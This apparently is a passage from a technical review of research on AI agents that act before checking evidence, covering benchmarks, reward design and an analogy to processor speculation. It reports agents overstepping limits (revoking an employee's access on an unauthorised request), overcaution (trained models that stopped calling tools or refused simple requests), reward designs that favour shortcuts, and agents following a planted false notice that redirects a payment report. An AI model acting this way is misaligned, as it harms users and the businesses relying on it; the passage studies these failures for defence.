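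*HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow a long company handbook, describes a failure of the same kind. GPT-5.5 received a message about an employee's departure from someone who lacked the authority the handbook required. It should have held the request and escalated it. In every trial the researchers examined, it instead revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure, even though it had itself retrieved every fact it needed to decide correctly.

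### Why agents that judge well still act too early

Most of the agents in SafeActBench judge proposed actions well, with Legacy scores above 90% for eight of the ten pairings. To compare judging with acting on the same tasks, Lin and colleagues gave three pairings 100 of the V1 cases in two forms. In the first, the agent received all the evidence and decided whether to allow a proposed action. In the second, it did the whole task itself. The three pairings judged 95% to 99% of the cases correctly but succeeded in only 28% to 52% when they had to do the whole task.

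All 100 proposed actions were valid, so an agent that always answered "allow" would have scored 100% as a judge. The same agents also rejected all 24 extra proposals that contained a wrong argument, so they were not always answering "allow".

To narrow down the cause, the researchers ran a second experiment with three versions of each of 33 tasks: one with a valid action, one with a wrong argument and one with a missing record. This time, they told the agent the proposed action in both forms, but in the interactive form it still had to find the evidence. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code chose the right verdict in 94.9% of cases when it had to search, compared with 100% when it received the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 93.9% and 99.0%. The gap was wider for some other pairings and reversed for one, partly because of badly formatted answers.

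So the stronger agents can find the relevant evidence when asked to judge a proposed action. Being asked is a hint that the action may be wrong. In ordinary work, the user has asked for a refund, the refund tool is available, and the call will probably succeed. The agent has to think to check whether the refund is allowed, work out which records would show this, and decide when it has read enough. This explanation fits both experiments, but it doesn't account for the whole difference, because the scoring also changed. An agent that reads four of six required records may reach the right verdict and pass the second experiment, but it would fail the V1 task.

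The support rule also doesn't account for probabilities or stakes. An agent that acts when it is 99% sure of the last fact fails the case, whether it is switching on a lamp or paying an invoice. Switching on the lamp might be sensible under the earlier comparison between the harm from waiting and the expected loss from acting early. Some of the early actions in SafeActBench may therefore be reasonable shortcuts. Most of them probably aren't, since agents in the missing-record experiment still acted about half the time when a decisive fact was unavailable.

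Lin and colleagues tested a procedure that makes an agent list its unresolved questions, choose lookups to answer them, and cite its evidence before acting. This should help if agents fail because they don't ask what they need to know. In single-action tasks, the success rate rose from 52.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and from 58.8% to 78.6% for Qwen in Qwen Code. Claude Opus 5 gained six percentage points, while GLM lost nearly five.

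On V3 tasks, however, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64.4% to 32.6% and Claude Opus 5 from 65.9% to 39.4%, though Qwen improved. The procedure required the agent to submit all its actions as one plan, with placeholders for results not yet available. This may have made it harder for the agent to adapt to what earlier actions returned. GPT-5.6 Sol also left more of its runs unfinished, so the placeholders are only one possible cause.

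### Evidence from the wrong source

An agent can also look something up but rely on a source it should have checked. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) tested for this with EnvTrustBench in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*. In one example, a user asks the agent to upload a payment report to a particular address on a server. The agent finds a notice saying that this address is out of use and that the report should be uploaded elsewhere. The notice is false, and the agent could find that out, but it sends the report to the new address.

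*Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, the EnvTrustBench paper, reports 3,850 runs covering 14 pairings of model and harness on 55 cases. Agents followed false evidence to a wrong result in 3,206 runs (83.3%), and the rate ranged from 55.3% to 96.7% across pairings. These figures don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because every case contained misleading evidence and the researchers used feedback from earlier cases to write later ones. They do show that looking something up before acting is not enough, because the agents in these failed runs would have passed a test that checked only for that.

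The same problem can affect a program that checks the agent. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a second model that reviews each action before it runs. This reviewer twice treated the agent's own statements as evidence, which the ledger in SafeActBench would not do. It approved a payment because the agent had stated that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, and it accepted the agent's statement that a certain flight existed. The booking system rejected both calls, so the database did not change and both tasks passed.

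### What order tests miss when agents batch

Lin and colleagues don't specify whether their harnesses allowed batches of tool calls, but their example runs show that at least some allowed several lookups at once. In a healthcare task, DeepSeek looked up a patient's identity and a laboratory request in a single response. It then took five actions in five separate responses, and each action after the first used a result from the one before.

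The study varied the harness, the evidence and the prompts, but not the number of calls per response, so it can't show how much batching contributes to early action. A direct test would run the same cases twice, once with batches allowed and once with the setting that limits the model to one call per response. The earlier comparison on web research doesn't show this either, because it involved no consequential actions.

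A test based on the order of calls can also give the wrong result when an agent makes several calls in one response. Suppose an agent checks whether room 4 is free and cancels room 2 in the same response, and the check returns "free" one second before the cancellation runs. A test based on when calls run would accept the cancellation as supported, even though the model wrote it before it could read the result of the check. *Near-Miss* searches the record of a run for an earlier lookup, so it could make the same mistake, depending on how it treats calls within one response. To avoid this, a test has to record which results were in the model's context when it wrote each call.

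This matters because agents often batch tool calls in the tasks researchers use for such tests. In the τ²-bench trials in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, among turns with tool calls, 34.5% of airline turns and 20.6% of retail turns contained more than one call. Many of these batches may have contained only lookups, which would be harmless.

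## Training agents to wait

Agents learn when to act partly from prompts and partly from training. Both often favour acting sooner.

### Prompts and rewards that favour speed

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for current Claude models, includes a prompt for developers with the line "Maximize use of parallel tool calls where possible to increase speed and efficiency." According to Anthropic, the models already batch calls well without the prompt, but adding it raises their success rate at batching to about 100%. The prompt also requires calls that "depend on previous calls to inform dependent values like the parameters" to run in sequence, and it forbids the model from guessing missing parameters.

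That proviso covers value dependence, but it doesn't clearly cover control dependence, as in the decision to cancel room 2. The wording in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* is broader. In coding and computer-use loops, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes makes one call per turn, which uses more tokens and time but doesn't affect the quality of its answers. Anthropic suggests a reminder after each round of results to "request every item that doesn't depend on another's result in this one response". Whether to cancel room 2 depends on another call's result, so a model that follows this reminder closely would wait.

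The same guide has a prompt for unattended agents. It tells the model to take reversible actions without asking, to stop for destructive ones, and to "check that the evidence actually supports that specific action" before changing a system. Anthropic warns that this prompt can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

A fixed quota of calls per turn, as in the web research study by Lin and colleagues, leaves the model less choice. An agent with a quota of three has to send three calls even if only one is ready. Sending the other two early is harmless for searches but not for cancellations.

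In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's many attempts at a task, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The choice of score can therefore change how many tool calls an agent makes. *ASTRA* (2026) compared three scores and kept the rest of the training the same. If an agent solves $\hat n$ of $n$ sub-tasks with $c$ calls, its recall is $r = \hat n / n$ and its precision is roughly $p = \hat n / c$. When the score was recall alone, the agent made more and more calls until training collapsed. When it was precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply. A combined score, $F_1 = 2pr/(p+r)$, kept both the number of turns and the training stable.

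But an agent can make a stable number of calls and still skip the check. Suppose a developer counts booking room 4 and cancelling room 2 as the two sub-tasks in the room booking. An agent that makes only those two calls scores 1. An agent that checks first makes three calls, so its precision is 2/3 and its score is 0.8. Checking therefore lowers the agent's reward by a fifth unless the developer also counts the check as a sub-task.

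*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) leaves some room for checks. It penalizes extra calls only when the agent makes over 50% more than the reference solution, so an agent can make six calls without penalty if the reference solution makes four. However, in tasks where the correct response is to call no tool, a single call lowers the reward from 1 to 0. This is reasonable if no tool could help, but it would be wrong for a refund request that the agent should refuse only after reading the customer's record.

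### When a lucky guess earns full marks

Most rewards depend on how a task ends. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) points out that a wrong early call may become visible only many turns later, which makes the failure hard to trace back to that call. An early action that happened to be right is even harder to correct, because it causes no failure.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the room booking task, and room 4 is free in nine tasks out of ten. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the final calendar is correct, plus 0.05 if it also saved a turn by cancelling room 2 without first reading the result of the check.

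| | Room 4 free (9 tasks in 10) | Room 4 occupied (1 task in 10) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Cancel at once | 1.05 | 0 | 0.945 |

Checking first earns more on average. But GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method, doesn't work with this average directly. It runs the same task several times and compares each run's reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

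$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the behaviour in that run more likely. Suppose the agent checks first in half the runs. If room 4 is free, the reward is 1.05 for cancelling at once and 1 for checking first. The mean is 1.025 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so $A_i$ is +1 for cancelling at once and −1 for checking. If the room is occupied, the rewards are 0 and 1, and the signs are reversed. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes a bonus of 0.05 count as much as a lost room. Since the room is free in nine tasks out of ten, training pushes the agent towards cancelling at once nine times as often as towards checking.

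Without the division, the one occupied task would outweigh the other nine (0.5 against 9 × 0.025 = 0.225). Without the bonus, only the occupied task would affect whether the agent checks, and it would favour checking.

The bonus is also too large relative to the loss. With the earlier figures of 17 cents for waiting and 50 dollars for losing both rooms, avoiding a wait is worth about 0.3% of the loss, so the bonus should be about 0.003. If the developer made room 4 free in every task, any bonus would favour acting early. The single-action cases in SafeActBench, where the requested action is always permitted, would have this problem if a developer used them for training and rewarded only the outcome.

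One remedy is to reward individual steps as well. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* does this only for failed runs, on the grounds that successful runs already meet all its criteria. If an agent acts before the evidence arrives and happens to be right, the run counts as successful and its steps are not rewarded individually, unless the criteria require the agent to check the evidence first.

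Naively designed rewards for single turns can also lower performance. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found drops of up to 14 percentage points on customer service tasks. They fixed this by measuring in actual runs how well each reward distinguished good runs from bad ones. But if "good" means a correct final state, this method could also favour acting early, because the early action coincides with success in nine of the ten room bookings.

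### Labels based on what the agent could know

Another approach is to judge each decision by the evidence available when the agent made it. *Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) does this for a simulated chemical plant. The decision makers are statistical models and fixed rules, not language models, but the choice is the same, between acting now and checking first.

In the central case, the readings from a group of sensors stop changing. Either a network link has failed or the module that digitises the readings has frozen, and the plant behaves the same either way. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour. After the wrong repair, the plant still runs on old readings and may drift towards an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the fault correctly 97% of the time.

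The dataset contains 9,908 decisions, each with 4 to 35 possible actions. To label a decision, the simulator saves the state of the plant, tries each action four times from that state, and records the cost over the next three hours. Mohammadi Ruzbahani calls the result a hindsight label because every trial runs with the cause that was actually present. The correct repair is nearly always among the options, and its trial goes well, so tracing the link first seems to add only delay and expense.

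For a belief label, the simulator also runs a twin of the episode, with the other cause but the same random events and the same earlier actions. It then tries every action in both versions and weights the costs by how likely each cause was, given the evidence so far. If $\pi$ is the probability of the true cause $c^*$ and $c'$ is the other cause, the label for action $a$ is

$$J^{b}(a) = \pi\, J(a \mid c^*) + (1-\pi)\, J(a \mid c').$$

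In the dataset, a trace costs 0.2 points, either repair costs 2, and a shutdown costs 100. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the link has failed and that a wrong repair always ends in a shutdown. Leaving out delays and wrong traces, the costs are:

| Action | Link failed | Module frozen | Belief label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the link | 2 | 102 | 42 |
| Replace the module | 102 | 2 | 62 |
| Trace, then repair | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

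Whichever cause is true, the correct repair scores 0.2 points higher than tracing first when judged in hindsight, but tracing scores about 40 points higher under the belief labels.

The hindsight and belief labels often disagree when both causes are possible. In episodes with the normal mix of faults, gathering evidence was the best choice in 1.6% of these ambiguous decisions by the hindsight labels and 15.5% by the belief labels. In harder episodes without a backup channel for the readings, the figures were 1.8% and 33.1%. Across all decisions, including clear ones, gathering was best in just over 1% by the hindsight labels. Even by the belief labels, acting or waiting was best in most ambiguous decisions, so an agent that always investigated would also do badly.

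Training on belief labels helped in the harder episodes. The best model's choices fell short of the best available action by 11% less when it was trained on belief labels than when it was trained on hindsight labels, and by 27% less in ambiguous decisions without a backup channel. In the normal mix, the choice of labels made no clear difference.

The gain is modest because hindsight labels and belief labels agree on average. Across many cases like the one in the table, the hindsight label for repairing the link is 2 in 60% of cases and 102 in the rest, which averages 42. Given enough data, a model that predicts costs from the evidence alone therefore learns the same thing from either kind of label, and belief labels mainly remove noise. Outcome rewards in the room booking also favour checking on average, until a bonus or the division by the standard deviation distorts them. But hindsight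 labels are misleading for judging a single decision, no matter how much data there is, because a well-timed check almost never has the best label.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani could calculate $\pi$ exactly because the simulator's settings determine it, but developers of office agents would have to estimate it. The belief labels still came out ahead in the harder episodes when $\pi$ was moderately wrong, but labels that committed to the likelier cause did worse than hindsight labels. Developers can also build the twins directly by pairing training tasks the way EpiSEM-Bench pairs its tests. An agent that cancels room 2 at once then succeeds in only one of the two versions.

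### Rewarding batches that respect dependences

Yue and colleagues wanted ParaAgent to batch calls only when the dependencies between them allowed it. Before training, they had three language models vote on how to label pairs of tools, with a fourth to break ties. The label was HARD if one tool needed a value or a change that the other produced, SOFT if the order might matter in some tasks, and NONE otherwise. They kept 43,087 hard links and 104,416 soft ones from about 3.4 million judgments on a library of 50,011 tools.

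During training, the agent writes a plan that lists the tools it will use, their dependences, and the batches in which it will call them. A plan scores zero if it names tools that the agent hasn't found. Otherwise, it earns:

- 0.1 for using only tools that the agent has found
- 0.2 for declaring every hard link and no unsupported ones
- 0.2 for an order that respects the hard links
- up to 0.5 for carrying the plan out, in proportion to the share of tools that run successfully after everything they depend on has succeeded in an earlier turn

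A call in the same batch doesn't count as earlier. If the plan is right but the agent sends one of four calls too soon, the score drops from 1 to 0.875. The program then multiplies the score by the quality of the final answer, so even a good plan earns nothing if it leads to a wrong answer.

ToolBench is a set of 765 requests that need one or more tools. ParaAgent, a trained agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B, solved 59.9% of them in at least one of two attempts. The best agent based on GPT-4.1 solved 55.5%. The best other agent based on Qwen3-4B solved 47.7% and took 19.5 turns on average, compared with 3.7 for ParaAgent. Batching didn't help an untrained Qwen3-4B agent, which solved 29.3% with batches and 30.9% with one call at a time.

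Yue and colleagues also trained versions with part of the reward missing. These figures are for a single attempt, and API-Bank is a second test with only 50 tasks:

| Reward | ToolBench | API-Bank | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.7% | 24% | 3.76 |
| No reward for plans | 44.6% | 18% | 3.52 |
| Plan reward ignores the final answer | 40.6% | 20% | 3.43 |

The paper suggests that without the plan reward, the agent sends dependent calls before their inputs are ready, so it uses fewer turns but completes fewer tasks. The results fit this explanation, but the change also removed the reward for writing a sound plan, and the comparison doesn't count early calls directly.

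The plan reward wouldn't stop an agent from cancelling room 2 too early, because that control dependence comes from one user's request, and labels on pairs of tools can't record it.

### Making early action worth nothing

Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *StateAlign* in pairs and gave no reward for acting early, even if the guess was right. They first tested Qwen3-8B on requests that lacked a value the tool needed. The model mentioned the missing value in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one case, it decided in its reasoning to ask for the user's phone number, then called the tool with "+1234567890". This failure resembles that of the agents in SafeActBench that judged well but acted too early.

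To build training tasks, Lu and colleagues took existing records of tool use and edited one condition at a time. In some versions, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In others, it should ask the user, look something up, decline because no suitable tool exists, or stop because the task is done. If the agent acts before it has obtained the missing information, the run ends with a reward of zero. A successful run earns

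$$0.8^{\,k-1} \times \alpha,$$

where $k$ is the step at which the agent acts, and $\alpha$ is 1, or 0.5 if it made extra calls. An agent that asks and then acts earns 0.8, and one that also makes an unnecessary call earns 0.4. Waiting therefore costs a little, and acting too early costs everything. The drawback is that a sensible check may count as an extra call if the original record didn't include it.

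When every run in a group earns the same reward, GRPO provides no training signal, so a second signal covers these groups. A fixed copy of the original model scores each piece of the agent's text twice, once given the current task and once given its twin. Text that fits the current task better than the twin gets a positive weight. If the agent speculates that it already has the phone number and then asks for it anyway, the speculation can still get a negative weight.

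After training, Qwen3-8B asked the user in 83.2% of the cases where its reasoning had mentioned the missing value, up from 68.8%. When the value was available, it still chose the right tool in 97.1% of cases, compared with 97.7% before training. When its reasoning had concluded that it should ask or do something else first, the original model made the call anyway 17.4% of the time, while the trained model did so 4.5% of the time. Accuracy on a general test of multi-turn tool use rose from 45.5% to 55.2%.

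Most of that last gain came from the edited tasks and the outcome reward, which together reached 53.0% without the second signal. But when no tools were available, outcome training alone slightly increased how often the model called tools that didn't exist, from 59.8% to 62.2% of cases. With the second signal, the rate was 56.1%. Lu and colleagues tested five models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, on short tasks.

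*IACM-RL* (2026) uses graded penalties instead. In tasks with several turns, the agent loses 0.8 for an invented argument and 0.5 for each redundant call. It therefore loses less for an unplanned lookup than for a guess, but a premature action with correct arguments carries no extra penalty.

### Teaching by example

Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to imitate good runs in EffectWorld, their simulated office. Every tool declares its effect: pure (it only computes), read, write, or destructive, the label for irreversible actions. A program replays each run and checks three rules:

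- Every destructive call follows a proposal that the user has confirmed.
- The agent doesn't repeat a write that would duplicate something.
- Every write follows a read of whatever it changes.

The program works from the declarations, so it needs no human labels or language model grader. But an agent could follow all three rules and still cancel room 2 too early, because it would only have to read the booking and get the user's confirmation, not check room 4. The program also compares the final state with the task's goal, but this catches the mistake only when room 4 is occupied.

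Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 correct runs, mixed with 15,000 public examples of tool use.

| Tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks of familiar kinds | 53% | 99% |
| Held-out office tasks, including new kinds | 52% | 81% |
| Online shopping with unfamiliar tools | 74% | 83% |

In the 498 familiar tasks, the original model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. After training, it made none.

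They then added examples of mistakes to the training, using 7,580 pairs that each showed a good and a bad next step at the same point, such as asking before a deletion and deleting without asking. Three methods of training against the bad steps all did worse than a control that received the same amount of extra training on good examples alone. Success rates were 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points lower on the held-out office tasks and 12.4 to 20.8 points lower in the shop.

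Some of the mistakes closely resembled behaviour that is correct in other tasks. After one method trained the model not to handle items one by one, the model's success rate at putting several products in a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. Repeat training runs for two of the methods gave mixed results for one of them, but neither repeat beat its control on the held-out tasks.

Fine-tuning on good examples also taught Qwen3-4B only the behavior those examples contained. When two contacts shared a first name, no version of the model asked which one the user meant, because the training runs never included such a question. In 22 of 45 of these tasks, the fine-tuned model invited the wrong person to a meeting.

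Confirming before acting transferred poorly to new tools. In 547 shopping tasks, the original model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times. The fine-tuned model did so 24 times, even though it completed more tasks overall. Three other small models went from one or two unconfirmed actions each to between 6 and 45 after fine-tuning.

Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had associated confirming with the names of the office tools, because it never saw the tools' declared effects. Adding the effects to the tool descriptions and renaming the tools in a third of the training runs lowered the count only from 24 to 19. Until the habit of confirming transfers better, it is safer to have the harness block unconfirmed destructive calls, as EffectWorld's harness does.

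### Agents that wait or ask too much

An agent can avoid every premature action by doing nothing. In one variant of the EffectWorld training, a tenth of the office tasks lacked the tool they needed, so the correct response to those was to decline. After this training, the small model Falcon3-3B almost stopped using the shopping tools, making 0.01 calls per task compared with 6.2 after the standard training. It broke none of the safety rules, but its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

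Something similar happened by accident to Qwen3-4B when it was trained on public examples that included stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...". It learned these too well and answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling the function it had been given. The problem did not show up in its 99% success rate on familiar office tasks. After Kovalenko and Redchych filtered the refusals out of the training data, the model called a function in all 400.

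The same reward should therefore cover both errors. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model to answer questions about financial tables and other texts, some of which were ambiguous. One part of the reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model gives to the correct answer, so a vague question earns little. The other part depends on whether the model should have asked at all:

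| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

On the main test, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Before training, with a standard prompt, it asked more often on clear questions (41%) than on ambiguous ones (33%). Without the table's bonus in the reward, the model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous questions, and without the other part of the reward, its answers after asking were worse.

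A rate of 26% still means many needless requests for clarification. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the model's requests were about clear questions.

The bonus may encourage this. Let $q$ be the chance that a question is ambiguous. On average, asking earns $0.3q - 0.3(1-q)$ and not asking earns $-0.3q$, so the bonus favours asking whenever $q$ is above one third. Under the earlier rule for waiting, if delay counts against the agent only when it turns out to be unnecessary, that threshold should fall as the stakes rise. If a needless question costs the user a dollar, the agent should ask about a 2-dollar mistake when $q$ is above 33%, and about a 50-dollar mistake when it is above 2%. The study by Li, Wu and Meng involved only answers, so one fixed bonus was workable. An agent that can both choose a page layout and delete records needs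 a reward that reflects the stakes of each action.

The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) varied when the agent received a clarification during a long task. Information about the goal helped only in about the first 10% of the run, while information about the inputs remained useful until about halfway. In 300 sessions where models chose when to ask, they asked about goals much too late, and one leading model never asked. A reward for asking should therefore shrink as the run goes on, and fastest for questions about the goal.

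## How processors run ahead safely, and how far the comparison holds

Processors also start work before they have the results it may depend on. They do so billions of times a second, and programs still produce the same answers as if their instructions had run one at a time. An agent that batches its calls has the same reason to run ahead but lacks most of the safeguards.

### Why processors don't wait

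A program is a list of instructions, written as if each one finished before the next began. Most instructions work on registers, the small numbered slots that hold the values in use. Some instructions take much longer than others. On IBM's System/360 Model 91, a large computer of the 1960s, an addition took 2 clock cycles, a multiplication 3 and a division 12. The machine had one circuit for adding and another for multiplying and dividing, because a single circuit for all three would have been slower at each (Tomasulo, 1967, *An Efficient Algorithm for Exploiting Multiple Arithmetic Units*). If the processor waited for each division to finish, the adder would sit idle for those 12 cycles.

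Running both circuits at once creates hazards, which are cases where the overlap could change the program's answer. The University of Virginia's *CS 6354* (2016), a set of lecture slides, describes data hazards as instructions having the wrong data because the processor didn't run them one at a time. For example:

```
r1 ← r2 ÷ r3
r4 ← r1 + r5
```

If the addition starts before the division has finished, it uses whatever r1 held before, without raising an error. Similarly, when an agent fixes a bug and runs the tests in one batch, and the harness starts the tests first, they run on the old code. A missing argument is slightly different because a register always holds some old value, but the agent's context may contain no meeting identifier, in which case the model makes one up.

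Results can also overwrite each other in the wrong order:

```
r1 ← r2 ÷ r3
r1 ← r4 + r5
```

The addition finishes first, and then the division replaces the new value with the older one. With tools, this can happen after a timeout. Suppose an agent's request to move a meeting to three o'clock times out, the user decides on four instead, and the agent moves it again. If the first request was still on its way, it may arrive last and put the meeting back at three. An idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because the service sees two different actions. (A later write can also run before an earlier read, as in the earlier example of the deposit and the balance.)

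A control hazard comes from a branch, an instruction that decides which instruction runs next:

```
1   if r1 ≠ 0, go to line 3
2   r2 ← 0
3   ...
```

Let r1 be the number of other teams that have booked room 4 at three, and let r2 be 1 while the user holds room 2. Line 2 gives up room 2. It doesn't use the value of r1, so it could run at any time, but it should run only if r1 is 0, and the processor can't check that until r1 arrives from memory. The agent that cancelled room 2 in the same batch as the check was in this position.

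### Holding, guessing and discarding

When an instruction is missing an input, the processor can hold it back and let the others continue. In Tomasulo's design, each arithmetic circuit has a few "reservation stations", three for the adder and two for the multiplier. An instruction waits in a station with the inputs it has. In place of a missing input, the station stores a tag, a short number identifying where the value will come from. When a result is ready, the hardware broadcasts it with its tag, and every station waiting for that tag copies the value. The instruction starts once it has all its inputs.

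Each register also stores the tag of the latest instruction due to write to it. A late result from an older instruction doesn't match that tag, so it can't overwrite a newer result. Lecture slides from Princeton University call this register renaming and list the Pentium 2 to 4 among the descendants of Tomasulo's design.

Agents can handle value dependences between tool calls in almost the same way as processors do between instructions. The placeholder `$1` in LLMCompiler acts as a tag, and so does a future.

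Tags don't help with a branch, because the instructions after it may already have all their inputs. Waiting at every branch would be slow, since branches are common. In one short loop that adds two lists of 100 numbers, every seventh instruction is a branch. Processors therefore guess which way a branch will go, usually from what it did before, and carry on. The branch in this loop goes back to the start 99 times and leaves once, so always guessing "go back" is right 99% of the time.

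Guessing would still help a processor if its guesses were much less accurate. Suppose waiting for a branch delays it by 10 cycles, and a wrong guess delays it by 12, the same 10 plus 2 to clean up. By the earlier rule, guessing saves time on average if $10 > 12(1-p)$, which is true whenever $p$ is above about 17%. The threshold for cancelling room 2 was 99.7%. The processor's threshold is much lower because it can throw away the work it did on a wrong guess.

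To do that, it must keep unconfirmed results apart from confirmed ones. Smith and Pleszkun (1988), in *Implementing Precise Interrupts in Pipelined Processors*, compared ways of doing this. Their concern was errors, not branches. When an instruction fails, they wanted the processor to stop in an exact state (they call it "precise"), in which:

- every instruction before the stopping point has taken effect
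- no instruction after it has
- the failing instruction has either completed or not started.

This lets the operating system repair the problem and resume the program from that point. A processor can lose its exact state in the loop above, where one instruction adds two numbers in 6 cycles and the next increments the loop counter in 2. If the addition overflows, the counter will already have increased. The Model 91 could stop in this kind of inexact state after some arithmetic errors. Tomasulo's tags ensured that each instruction got the right inputs, but not that instructions took effect in the right order.

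One remedy is a reorder buffer:

1. Each instruction takes the next place in a queue when it starts.
2. Instructions finish in any order, and their results go into the queue instead of the registers.
3. When the oldest instruction has finished, the hardware checks it for an error. If there is none, the hardware writes the result to its register and moves on to the next in line.
4. If there is an error, the hardware writes nothing more.

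Writes to main memory also wait until all earlier instructions are known to be free of errors, which is called committing in program order. Later processors use the same queue for branches and drop everything behind a branch they guessed wrong.

The safeguard need not slow a processor much. Smith and Pleszkun simulated 14 numerical programs running on a Cray-1S, a supercomputer that lacked it. Forcing instructions to finish in order slowed the machine by 16%. A reorder buffer with eight entries slowed it by 12%, or by only 3% if waiting instructions could take their inputs directly from the buffer.

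They also describe a "history buffer", which lets each instruction change its register at once but saves the old value. After an error, the hardware restores the old values, starting with the most recently saved. An agent that rebooks room 2 after cancelling it too early does something similar. But another team can take room 2 before the agent rebooks it, whereas nothing else can take a register while the processor is working.

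### Running ahead in software

Databases face the same problem when many programs read and change the same records. The usual protection is a lock, which keeps other programs away from a record while one program uses it. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, argued that locks are often unnecessary. If two programs each use one of 1,000 equally popular records at a time, they need a lock for only about one in 1,000 transactions (groups of reads and writes that belong together).

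In Kung and Robinson's method, a transaction reads shared data but writes only to private copies. When it finishes, the database checks whether any other transaction that committed in the meantime changed anything the first had read. If not, the database applies the private changes to the shared data. Otherwise, it discards them and restarts the transaction. If the transaction keeps failing, the database reruns it with all other writes blocked. Query results must pass the same check, because Kung and Robinson treat returning a result as equivalent to a write.

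Suppose two office agents both read that room 4 is free, and each prepares a booking. The first agent commits its booking. The second agent's transaction then fails its check because a record it read has since changed, so the agent starts again and reads "occupied".

This check wouldn't prevent the cancellation of room 2. If the cancellation is a transaction of its own, it reads only the record for room 2, which nobody else has changed, so the database commits it. The method guarantees consistent data only for decisions made within a transaction, and the agent decided to cancel before this one began.

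Nightingale, Chen and Flinn (2005), in *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System*, applied guessing to files shared over a network. Before a program opens a file that its computer has already stored, the computer checks with the server whether the file has changed. It almost never has, but the program has to wait for the reply. In their design, the file system assumes the file is unchanged, and an addition to Linux called Speculator saves a copy of the program's state and lets the program continue. If the file has changed, Speculator restores the saved state and the program tries again.

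Speculator keeps anything that depends on the guess from reaching the screen or the network until the answer arrives. If the program tries something that may be impossible to undo, such as restarting the computer, Speculator makes it wait. If the program sends a signal to a second program, Speculator also saves the second program's state so that it can restore both.

Saving the state of a small program took 52 microseconds. The guesses made a widely used file system more than twice as fast on a local network, and more than 14 times as fast with a network delay of 30 milliseconds.

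The first version of Speculator stopped a guessing program at every request to the operating system, which was slow but always correct. The researchers then allowed one kind of request after another as they worked out which were safe. A harness could likewise run a tool early only after a developer has shown that doing so is safe.

### Where the comparison breaks down

When a model batches the check on room 4 with the cancellation of room 2, it runs past a branch, as a processor does. A processor stores which way it expected the branch to go and compares this with the outcome. Likewise, the file system that uses Speculator checks its own assumption and reports the result to Speculator. But the batch doesn't contain the assumption "room 4 is free", so the harness can't check it against the result "occupied" and can't determine when to discard the cancellation.

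Tool calls also don't list what they read or change, and they affect files and services, as Yu and colleagues point out in their work applying Tomasulo's approach to coding agents. A processor instruction, by contrast, names its registers, and when it uses main memory, the processor can compare the addresses. A tool call that runs the tests might read any file in the project, a settings file elsewhere on the computer, or a database that another team is updating. Two calls can also refer to the same thing by different names. If "room 4" and "the boardroom" are one room, a harness that compares arguments will treat two conflicting bookings as independent. Developers can label what each tool reads and changes, but the labels help only if they are complete.

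Many effects can't be withdrawn either. A harness can hold an email for a few seconds before passing it on, much as a processor holds back a write to memory. This works because the agent rarely needs anything from the mail server. It doesn't work for booking room 4, because the agent needs to know whether the booking succeeded, and the calendar can't confirm a booking that the harness hasn't sent. A processor can compute a result without making it public. For a booking, the two are often the same step. (Discarded work is not perfectly hidden in processors either, as the Spectre attacks showed.)

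Speculator could contain a program's effects because everything the program did to the outside world went through the operating system. A harness similarly controls which calls it sends, but it loses control of a call's effects once the call reaches a service. When the agent cancels a meeting, the calendar may immediately email all the guests.

### When one call in a batch fails

If the second of five calls in a batch failed, a processor would keep the first, discard the last three, and rerun them after handling the error, whereas harnesses have followed other rules.

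In issue 22264 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository, a user complained that one failed call cancelled the rest of the batch. In the user's example, Claude sent five edits to different files, and one failed because an earlier edit had changed the text it was supposed to replace. The harness then cancelled the other edits with the message "Sibling tool call errored", and Claude had to reread the files and retry each edit. The user wanted edits to separate files to succeed or fail independently.

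Anthropic has since moved in that direction. According to the news digest Matins (2026), a change in spring 2026 stopped failed read-only shell commands, such as searches and directory listings, from cancelling the other calls. On 2 June, Anthropic extended this to every failed shell command. The changelog entry names only shell commands, but it also says that each tool now returns its own result, which suggests that the change covers the edits in the complaint too. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (Ishikawa, 2026) says the change makes running several commands together more robust.

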